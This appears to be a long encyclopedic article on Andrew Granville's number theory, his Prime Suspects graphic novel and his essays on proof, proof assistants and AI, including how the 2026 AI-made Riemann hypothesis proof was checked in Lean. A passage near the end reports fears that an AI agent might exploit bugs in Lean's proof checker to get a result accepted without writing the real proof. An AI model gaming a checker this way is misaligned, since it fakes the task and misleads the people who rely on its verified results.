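The new test starts from a common student mistake, which Granville called the Child's Binomial Theorem: (x + y)ⁿ = xⁿ + yⁿ. The formula is usually wrong, but it holds for prime n if one ignores multiples of n. For instance, (x + 1)⁵ = x⁵ + 5x⁴ + 10x³ + 10x² + 5x + 1, and 5 divides all the middle coefficients. In (x + 1)⁴ the middle coefficients are 4, 6 and 4, and 4 does not divide 6. In general, n is prime if and only if it divides every middle coefficient of (x + 1)ⁿ. If n is prime, it appears in the numerator of each of these coefficients, and nothing in the denominator can cancel it. If n is composite with a prime factor p, the coefficient of xᵖ has one factor of p too few for n to divide it.

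That is a complete test for primes, but it is far too slow to be practical because (x + 1)ⁿ has n + 1 coefficients. Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena chose a fairly small number r and checked the identity after replacing xʳ by 1, xʳ⁺¹ by x and so on. This leaves at most r coefficients, and repeated squaring then gives the nth power in at most about 2 log₂ n multiplications.

The reduction discards information, so some composite numbers may slip through. With r = 1, every power of x becomes 1, and the identity only requires n to divide 2ⁿ − 2. That is Fermat's test for a = 2, and 341 = 11 × 31 passes it. The three authors found conditions that rule out such failures. First, the smallest k for which nᵏ leaves remainder 1 on division by r must be greater than (log n)². Second, n must not be a perfect power or have a prime factor up to r. Then n is prime if and only if the reduced identity

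(x + a)ⁿ = xⁿ + a

holds, up to multiples of n, for every whole number a from 1 to √r log n.

Granville gave a full proof that this works. If a composite n passed for every such a, it would also pass for all products of the polynomials x + a. The conditions make the lower bound on the number of different products larger than the upper bound, which is impossible.

For a number of 100 decimal digits, r has to be at least about 110,000, and the test then needs at least that many values of a. This is far less work than handling 10¹⁰⁰ coefficients, but it is still slow. The original algorithm takes about d^7.5 steps, and Hendrik Lenstra and Pomerance reduced this to about d⁶. When Granville wrote, no program based on the new test came close to handling the 10,000-digit primes that mathematicians had already verified with elliptic curves. Daniel Bernstein estimated that later ideas had made the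 test two million times faster, but warned that this did not necessarily make it fast.

The test mattered because it was the first polynomial-time method that was both certain and free of unproved assumptions. The 2026 proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis means that a version of the Miller–Rabin test now has both properties too, and it takes only about d⁴ steps.

Granville also asked why the experts had missed the test, since most of its ingredients were well known. He credited the three authors with combining them cleverly, and suggested that as outsiders they were less aware of what was supposed to be too hard. He wrote that they "trod where number theorists fear to tread". The Canadian Mathematical Society cited the article in 2006 as typical of his "mastery of the art of exposition", and the article won the 2008 Chauvenet Prize.

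### Races between primes

In *Prime Number Races* (Granville and Martin, 2006), Granville and Greg Martin of the University of British Columbia divided the odd primes into two teams, those of the form 4n + 1 and those of the form 4n + 3. The teams are even in the long run, but the article's first table shows the 4n + 3 team ahead at every point listed. Up to 100,000, it leads by 4,808 to 4,783. They then confessed that "we cheated" by choosing which points to print. The 4n + 1 team first takes the lead at 26,861, loses it at the next prime, 26,863, and does not lead again until 616,841. John Littlewood had proved in 1914 that each team takes the lead infinitely often.

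The bias towards primes of the form 4n + 3 comes from the squares of primes. Riemann's method of counting treats the square of a prime as half a prime, and on average this combined count is split evenly between the forms 4n + 1 and 4n + 3. The square of every odd prime has the form 4n + 1, so there tend to be fewer actual primes of that form. To explain the fluctuations, Granville and Martin first built a straight line out of sine waves, as an engineer might build up a sound. They then did the same for the lead in the race, where each zero of an L-function contributes one wave.

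How often the 4n + 3 team leads depends on how one counts. The plain percentage of numbers x at which it is ahead does not approach a limit. In 1994 Michael Rubinstein and Peter Sarnak gave each x the weight 1/x instead, and found that the team leads 99.59% of the time. Their proof assumed the generalized Riemann hypothesis and a conjecture that the heights of the zeros satisfy no simple linear equations. The 2026 proof removes the first assumption, but the second is a separate conjecture.

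The MAA gave the article a Ford Award in 2007. The subject has since become a field, comparative prime number theory, and Martin and eleven co-authors published a guide to its literature in 2025. Mathematical Research Postcards (2025) described a four-way race between the possible last digits of primes. The digits 3 and 7 hold the first two places about 84.5% of the time. This fits the explanation by squares, because the squares of primes other than 2 and 5 end in 1 or 9.

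Granville won a second Ford Award in 2009 for "Prime Number Patterns", about Green and Tao's theorem on arithmetic progressions of primes. He made conjectures about more elaborate patterns that might lie beyond the theorem, and was surprised to find that many of them followed fairly directly from it, according to MAA (2009). Magic squares illustrate how this can happen. The numbers 1 to 9 fit into a square in which every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15. The primes 199, 409, 619 and so on up to 1,879 form a progression of nine terms. Replacing 1 with the first prime, 2 with the second and so on gives a magic square of primes in which every line adds up to 3,117. Green and Tao's theorem implies that there are infinitely many such progressions, and so infinitely many such squares. Academia Europaea also lists a Halmos–Ford award from the MAA in 2019.

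### *Prime Suspects*

Granville and his older sister Jennifer, a screenwriter and producer, first wrote *Prime Suspects* as a screenplay, which they finished in 2009. They wanted a larger audience than mathematical writing usually gets, according to the Pacific Institute for the Mathematical Sciences' page *MSI*. A rehearsed reading took place on 12 December 2009 at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. The poster, Number Theory Foundation's *Mathematical Science Investigation (MSI)*, invited the audience to "groan at the mathematical puns". A free staged reading at a mathematics institute in Berkeley in April 2011 ran out of seats, according to MSRI's *MSI (Mathematical Science Investigation)* (2011). Princeton University Press published the story in 2019 as a graphic novel drawn by the Toronto graphic designer Robert J. Lewis. The book includes the score of a piece that the musician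 Robert Schneider composed after hearing an early reading.

The plot is a police investigation. Officers B. Green and T. Tao find the body of Arnie Int, a lieutenant in the Integer crime family. The ballet dancer Daisy Permutation is also dead, and Detective Jack von Neumann suspects a connection. He calls in Professor Gauss, a forensic mathematician, whose students Emmy Germain and Sergei Langer compete to become his research assistant. At the morgue, Germain reaches into Int's chest and pulls out a clump of tissue shaped like the prime number 7309. Langer thinks integers and permutations are about as similar as "apples and iPhones", but the rest of the book shows that the two are alike.

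A permutation is a rearrangement of a set of objects, and it can be broken up into cycles. If five people change seats so that A takes B's seat, B takes C's and C takes A's, while D and E swap, the permutation has one cycle of length three and one of length two. Cycles are the indivisible parts of a permutation, as primes are of an integer. Of the N! permutations of N objects, (N − 1)!, or exactly 1 in N, consist of a single cycle. About 1 in log x integers near x is prime, where log is the natural logarithm, which suggests matching N with log x. Near 10⁹, log x is about 20.7, so about 1 in 21 integers is prime, just as 1 in 21 permutations of 21 objects is a single cycle.

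The same translation works for many other questions. A typical permutation of N objects has about log N cycles, and a typical integer near x has about log log x prime factors, as G. H. Hardy and Srinivasa Ramanujan proved. Both counts are about 3 in the example. Both also follow a bell curve around their typical value, a result known for integers as the Erdős–Kac theorem. The largest parts match too, since about 31% of large integers have no prime factor greater than their square root, and about 31% of permutations of many objects have no cycle longer than half the number of objects. The match is only statistical, because no particular integer corresponds to a particular permutation. The story uses a third victim, Polly Nomial, to extend the comparison to polynomials over finite fields, where about 1 in N polynomials of degree N cannot be factored.

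The book shows research before the proof, when people notice a resemblance, guess at a rule and look for more evidence. This seems deliberate, since Granville later told Quanta Magazine that popular accounts make mathematics look like pure thought, when it is an experimental process full of "often wrong guesses". His essays on proof discuss how mathematicians come to accept such a guess as true. The book also shows the social side of research through the students' rivalry, their dependence on Gauss and the obstacles Germain faces as a woman.

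Mathematicians and philosophers mostly liked *Prime Suspects*. Linowitz, a number theorist at Oberlin College, read it in one sitting and recommended it "in the strongest terms" in a review. Mancosu (2020), in *Book Review*, praised it for giving a taste of mathematical discovery. Gasarch, in *Review of Prime Suspects*, wrote his verdict as a conversation in which Ramanujan admires the intuition and Hardy finds the lack of rigour disturbing.

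It is less clear how much a reader without the background can learn from the book. The reviewer in The Horror Report's *Prime Suspects* (2020) had hoped for a mystery that anyone could follow "without needing a master's degree in mathematics". Marco Abate, in a review excerpted on a bookseller's page, The Nile's *Prime Suspects*, recommended the book but warned that non-mathematicians might find some passages too technical. The strongest evidence comes from a favourable review, Physics World's *Death by prime numbers* (2020). Its author, who had studied physics, enjoyed the book and went on to read more, but misstated its central fact, giving the number of primes up to N as about log N instead of N/log N. He concluded that the story is there to arouse curiosity and that the explanations are in Granville's essay at the back, which seems fair.

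### Textbooks

Granville has also written a series of textbooks for the American Mathematical Society (AMS). *Number Theory Revealed* appeared in 2019 in two versions, a shorter *Introduction* and an expanded *Masterclass*. The sequel, *Analytic Number Theory Revealed: A First Guide to Prime Numbers*, came out in October 2025 for advanced undergraduates and beginning graduate students. Its main goal is to prove the prime number theorem, but the AMS contents list also includes the corrected version of Cramér's model, the bias in prime number races and several chapters on the "anatomies" from *Prime Suspects*. Reviewing the book, Berg (2026) called the approach "compact, clear, and thorough" and wished he had had it when he supervised a student's thesis on primes in arithmetic progressions. The book also has a chapter on the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which was still a conjecture when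 the book appeared, thirteen months before Alpöge's proof.

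## How did Granville come to write on AI and proof, and how have the arguments fared?

Granville became interested in the nature of proof when a philosopher contacted him about some of his earlier writing. "I got to thinking about how we arrive at our truths," he told Quanta Magazine in August 2023. He had just set out his answer in *Accepted Proofs* (2023), a long article in the *Annals of Mathematics and Philosophy*. A shorter companion, *Proof in the Time of Machines* (2023), appeared in April 2024 in a special issue of the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society* on computers and mathematics. By the summer of 2025, when he gave a public lecture on AI to the Canadian Mathematical Society, he had changed his mind about what AI could do.

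### Why mathematicians believe a proof

In a formal proof, the author writes out every inference back to the axioms, so a machine can check the proof. Mathematicians rarely work this way. When Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead tried to build up mathematics from axioms in the early twentieth century, even simple sums took an enormous amount of space. Most published proofs are what Granville calls intuitive proofs, written for experts and leaving out steps those experts can supply.

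In Granville's account, the purpose of an intuitive proof is to persuade. An expert referee compares it with arguments she already knows and focuses on what is new. A leading journal once asked Granville to referee a 104-page paper that built on several hundred pages of other recent work. The review took him weeks, even though he trusted the authors' technical skill enough not to check every detail.

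He defended this practice by arguing that good proofs are robust, meaning that someone can repair small errors without changing the proof's plan. After publication, other mathematicians use the theorem and fit it with what they know. Serious mistakes usually emerge then, when someone deduces something implausible from the result, as Granville and Soundararajan did with the 2003 work on prime gaps.

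Granville's best example of a robust plan is Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Wiles had three hours of lectures in 1993 to explain seven years of work, so he gave a sketch. Most of his audience believed it because he had an excellent record and every step looked feasible to the experts in the room. When he wrote out the details, one part failed, and he withdrew the claim. He kept the overall plan, tried small changes and then larger ones, and eventually closed the gap with his former student Richard Taylor.

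The system failed with Daniel Biss's work in topology. In the early 2000s Biss published in the *Annals of Mathematics* and other top journals. His main result seemed plausible to the experts, but a mistake in one proposition deep inside the *Annals* paper invalidated it. Nikolai Mnev, in St Petersburg, found the mistake and quietly told Biss and other specialists. After four years without a correction, Mnev published his observations because he worried that people would build on the work. In 2017 another journal retracted a 2002 paper by Biss on the grounds that its definitions were ambiguous and most of its results were false.

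The two cases are hard to tell apart when the proofs are accepted. Both times, experts saw a persuasive plan and assumed the details would work. Mathematicians may learn whether a plan is robust only when someone tries to repair it, and Granville conceded that there is perhaps no correct answer to when they should give up on one.

### Is a computer check more secure?

The user of a proof assistant enters definitions and arguments, and the program accepts a step only if it can derive that step from what it already has. If it can't, the user has to supply more detail. Leonardo de Moura released Lean, the proof assistant that Granville discusses most, as open source in 2013, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026).

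Lean became widely known among mathematicians in 2021, when Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist, asked its users to check part of a proof that worried him. They found that he had incorrectly assumed that a certain set of numbers must contain its greatest lower bound, and he repaired the slip. Scholze gained confidence from watching the team run into the difficulties he had expected, rather than from Lean's approval alone. He told Granville that a blanket stamp of approval would have made him "extremely suspicious".

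Granville concluded that proof assistants are useful, especially where a proof depends on complicated new definitions, but not clearly more secure than human checking. Their checks depend on the people who translate proofs into code. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London who made Lean popular among mathematicians, gave him the example of Pythagoras's theorem. Two users could prove different statements under that name. One might place the triangle in a coordinate system and calculate a length, while another might follow Euclid and define only what it means for two shapes to have the same area.

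A computer check of a proof also depends on software and hardware. Granville cited estimates of one bug per hundred lines in commercial software and perhaps one per 10,000 in the most careful work. In 1994, errors in a number theory calculation led Thomas Nicely to discover that Intel's Pentium chip got some divisions wrong. Granville added that formal proofs are fragile because a single error casts doubt on much else, and nobody can read the code well enough to judge how much.

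Some of this is less worrying than it sounds, because Lean normally rejects a false step, so most human errors stop the check instead of corrupting it. People still have to get the definitions and the statement of the theorem right, but these are usually far shorter than the proof. The bug rates matter mainly for the checker, which is small. De Moura (2025) pointed out that users don't have to trust even this checker, because they can export a proof to someone else's or write their own.

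In *When is a computer proof a proof?* (2023), Lawrence Paulson, the Cambridge computer scientist who created the proof assistant Isabelle, went further. He was defending formal proofs in general rather than answering Granville. He argued that it is harder to get a proof past a machine than past knowledgeable mathematicians, who already rely on tens of thousands of pages of other people's work. His example was the 1976 proof of the four colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any map if neighbouring countries must differ. Critics worried about errors in the computer code, but nobody seemed worried about errors in the roughly ten thousand cases that people investigated by hand, even though one of the authors gave much of that work to his 13-year-old daughter. Paulson admitted that most formal proofs are illegible, though he had written examples to show that they need not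 be.

Granville proposed two remedies. The first was to have different programs, running on computers with different chips, check each proof, because they are unlikely to all fail at the same point. He described this as refereeing within a community of machines. The second was for proof assistants to produce output that mathematicians can read, with links that let readers expand a step only as far as they need. Patrick Massot and his colleagues were already developing such tools.

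### Zeilberger's objection

Doron Zeilberger of Rutgers University has proved theorems with computers for many years and names his computer, Shalosh B. Ekhad, as his collaborator. In *Opinion 189* (June 2024), he complained that the *Bulletin*'s special issue had ignored him, and predicted that Granville's concerns about proof and verification would be "moot and even laughable in 100 years".

His argument starts from a result he attributes to Kurt Gödel, that most short mathematical statements have extremely long proofs. It follows, he says, that anything a person or machine can prove in full must be trivial. He predicts that the interesting theorems of the future will have partly rigorous proofs at best, and that most will rest on experiment or plausible reasoning. He compared mathematicians who use proof assistants to the young rabbis who asked the physicist Richard Feynman whether electricity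 is fire, only because they wanted to know whether they could use it on the Sabbath.

Paulson had rejected that kind of evidence a year earlier, noting that extensive calculations supported the Riemann hypothesis, then unproved, but "absolutely nobody accepts that as a proof". Granville's subject gives good reason for caution, since anyone who stopped the prime race at 26,860 would conclude that primes of the form 4n + 1 never lead. Long proofs can also establish important facts. Paulson's favourite example is an enormous computer search that in 1989 ruled out a projective plane of order 10, a particular arrangement of 111 points and 111 lines. The result had major consequences for combinatorics.

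The 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis fits half of Zeilberger's argument. The hypothesis can be stated in one line, and written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). But the proof is fully rigorous, and nobody regards the theorem as trivial.

### What Granville expected of AI

In 2023 Granville saw little prospect of machines finding deep proofs. He told Quanta Magazine that ChatGPT and similar programs "are not thinking". They used word associations learned from many examples, so he thought they were unlikely to "transcend their training data". The evidence he had discussed in *Accepted Proofs* supported this view. In 2022 Google DeepMind's AlphaTensor had found faster ways to multiply matrices of about 20 sizes, but the improvement was never more than 5%, and the program had produced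 no new general theorem.

He was more hopeful about using models to search the literature. He said that in perhaps five years he might describe a half-remembered result to a model and get back a correct version, and that later a model might find methods from elsewhere that a mathematician would not have thought to use.

By April 2025 he had abandoned the first of these views. He said in Quanta Magazine's *Mathematical Beauty, Truth and Proof in the Age of AI* (2025) that the new models "absolutely blow apart where I thought the limitations were", and that most of his colleagues were refusing to face this. He now worried that if mathematicians handed the routine parts of proofs to machines, they might lose an understanding that, in his experience, comes from "getting your hands dirty". He kept some of his earlier scepticism in his lecture that summer, *Will AI really change how we teach and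 develop research-level mathematics?* Its abstract describes many claims about AI as less extraordinary than their promoters suggest, but adds that "change is coming, and fast".

### The proofs of 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. According to Williams, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger result on 20 November. Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis the same day.

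These proofs refute the 2023 forecast on the question that mattered most to Granville, whether machines could outdo mathematicians at proof. Yates expects people to remember the Riemann proof as a turning point, when it became clear that AI was better than humans at what may be the hardest kind of thinking they do. Human guidance does not explain all such results. Alpöge worked with Claude for months, but OpenAI had released 377 results in October, most of them from a single prompt.

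A narrower version of the forecast is harder to refute. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said that the Riemann argument draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years, so one could say that Claude only recombined what it had learned. But that would still be an achievement by Granville's standards, since he had praised the inventors of the fast primality test for doing the same.

The forecast about the literature has held up better and was, if anything, too cautious. In the Riemann proof, a model used methods from across a whole field, which Granville had expected only at a later stage. In a smaller case from the same year, Liam Price, who had no formal training in mathematics and had not yet been to university, used ChatGPT to solve one of Erdős's problems, and Nature reported that its strategy surprised specialists.

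### How mathematicians checked the Riemann proof

Alpöge published his Lean code without a paper. An ordinary referee could not realistically have checked a written version, because 250,000 pages, at two weeks per hundred, would take almost a century.

Eight days before the announcement, Buzzard had posted four questions to ask about any proof in Lean, and the Lean community worked through them in a day. The formal statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, where experts had examined it carefully. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code and obtained the same exported proof. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem he had proved was the one in Mathlib. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof.

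This answers Granville's worry about Pythagoras's theorem, because anyone who knows Lean can read the short statement and see that it is the right one. It also carries out much of his proposal for machine referees. Lean's developers had recommended independent checkers for years, so the idea may not have come from him.

Events also showed why the precaution was necessary. Joachim Breitner's *Riemann con leche* (2026) described a spike that year in bugs found in Lean's kernel, the small program that decides whether a proof is accepted, and in other checkers. AI models had become very good at finding them. Some people feared that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of writing the proof it had been asked for, although Breitner had never seen one try without being told to. The developers responded with more checkers. A public site for comparing them opened in April, according to Lean's website,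 and had 36 by December.

Breitner had also just written a checker whose correctness he had formally verified. This partly answers Granville's question of how anyone could prove that a proof checker works. Verification cannot remove every assumption, because Gödel showed that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Granville stressed this limit in both essays.

Granville was therefore right that checkers contain errors and that safety comes from using several. His broader claim, that a formal check is no more secure than most human work, is now difficult to defend. The same day, Ravi Vakil posted a human-written proof of the same hypothesis, a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo. Within hours, readers using AI models reported problems in it.

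Granville's account of how mathematicians come to accept proofs also needs revision. He wrote in 2023 that formal proofs played only a peripheral role. By September 2026, researchers on the Navier–Stokes problem were using Lean to claim a theorem before they had written a proper explanation, and Buckmaster held back one result because it had not yet been verified in Lean, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026). Mochizuki's work on the abc conjecture had not been generally accepted because experts could not follow it, but the Lean community declared "full confidence" in Alpöge's far longer proof before anyone had understood it. Acceptance was still a social process, since people decided which checks would count and vetted the theorem's statement themselves, but it no longer required experts to follow the argument.

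### Does a proof have to be understood?

Only the proposal about readable output has yet to be carried out for the Riemann hypothesis. In *Accepted Proofs*, Granville asked whether a proof that nobody can understand in detail is really a proof, since its purpose is to increase understanding as well as establish truth. He quoted the number theorist Pierre Deligne, who said, "I believe in a proof if I understand it."

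*On the current debate about AI replacing Mathematicians*, an essay on the Weizmann Institute's website, disputes that understanding is a test of a proof's validity. Most mathematicians use many results in their research that they don't really understand. Someone who dislikes a computer proof can fairly say that it is uninteresting because it gives no insight, or can point to a gap between what the program was supposed to do and what it did. Neither objection makes understanding a condition of proof, and people can close the gap. Separating correctness from understanding in this way seems the better view, and the checks on Alpöge's code addressed this kind of gap.

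It does not answer Granville's other point, that mathematicians read proofs to find ideas they can reuse. In 2025 Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto said he would happily learn a proof of the Riemann hypothesis from a language model that could explain it to him. So far he has the proof but not the explanation, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects extracting the ideas to take years. Mathematicians clearly want them. When the number theorist Jack Thorne spoke about the proof in Cambridge, the audience almost overflowed the lecture theatre, according to Plus Magazine's *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

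The rules of the Clay prizes, which offer a million dollars each for the Riemann and Navier–Stokes problems, also still follow the older standard. They require publication in a refereed journal, a two-year wait and general acceptance by mathematicians, and Granville cited them in 2023 as a sign of faith in community verification. Any public comments he has made about the 2026 proofs are not easy to find.
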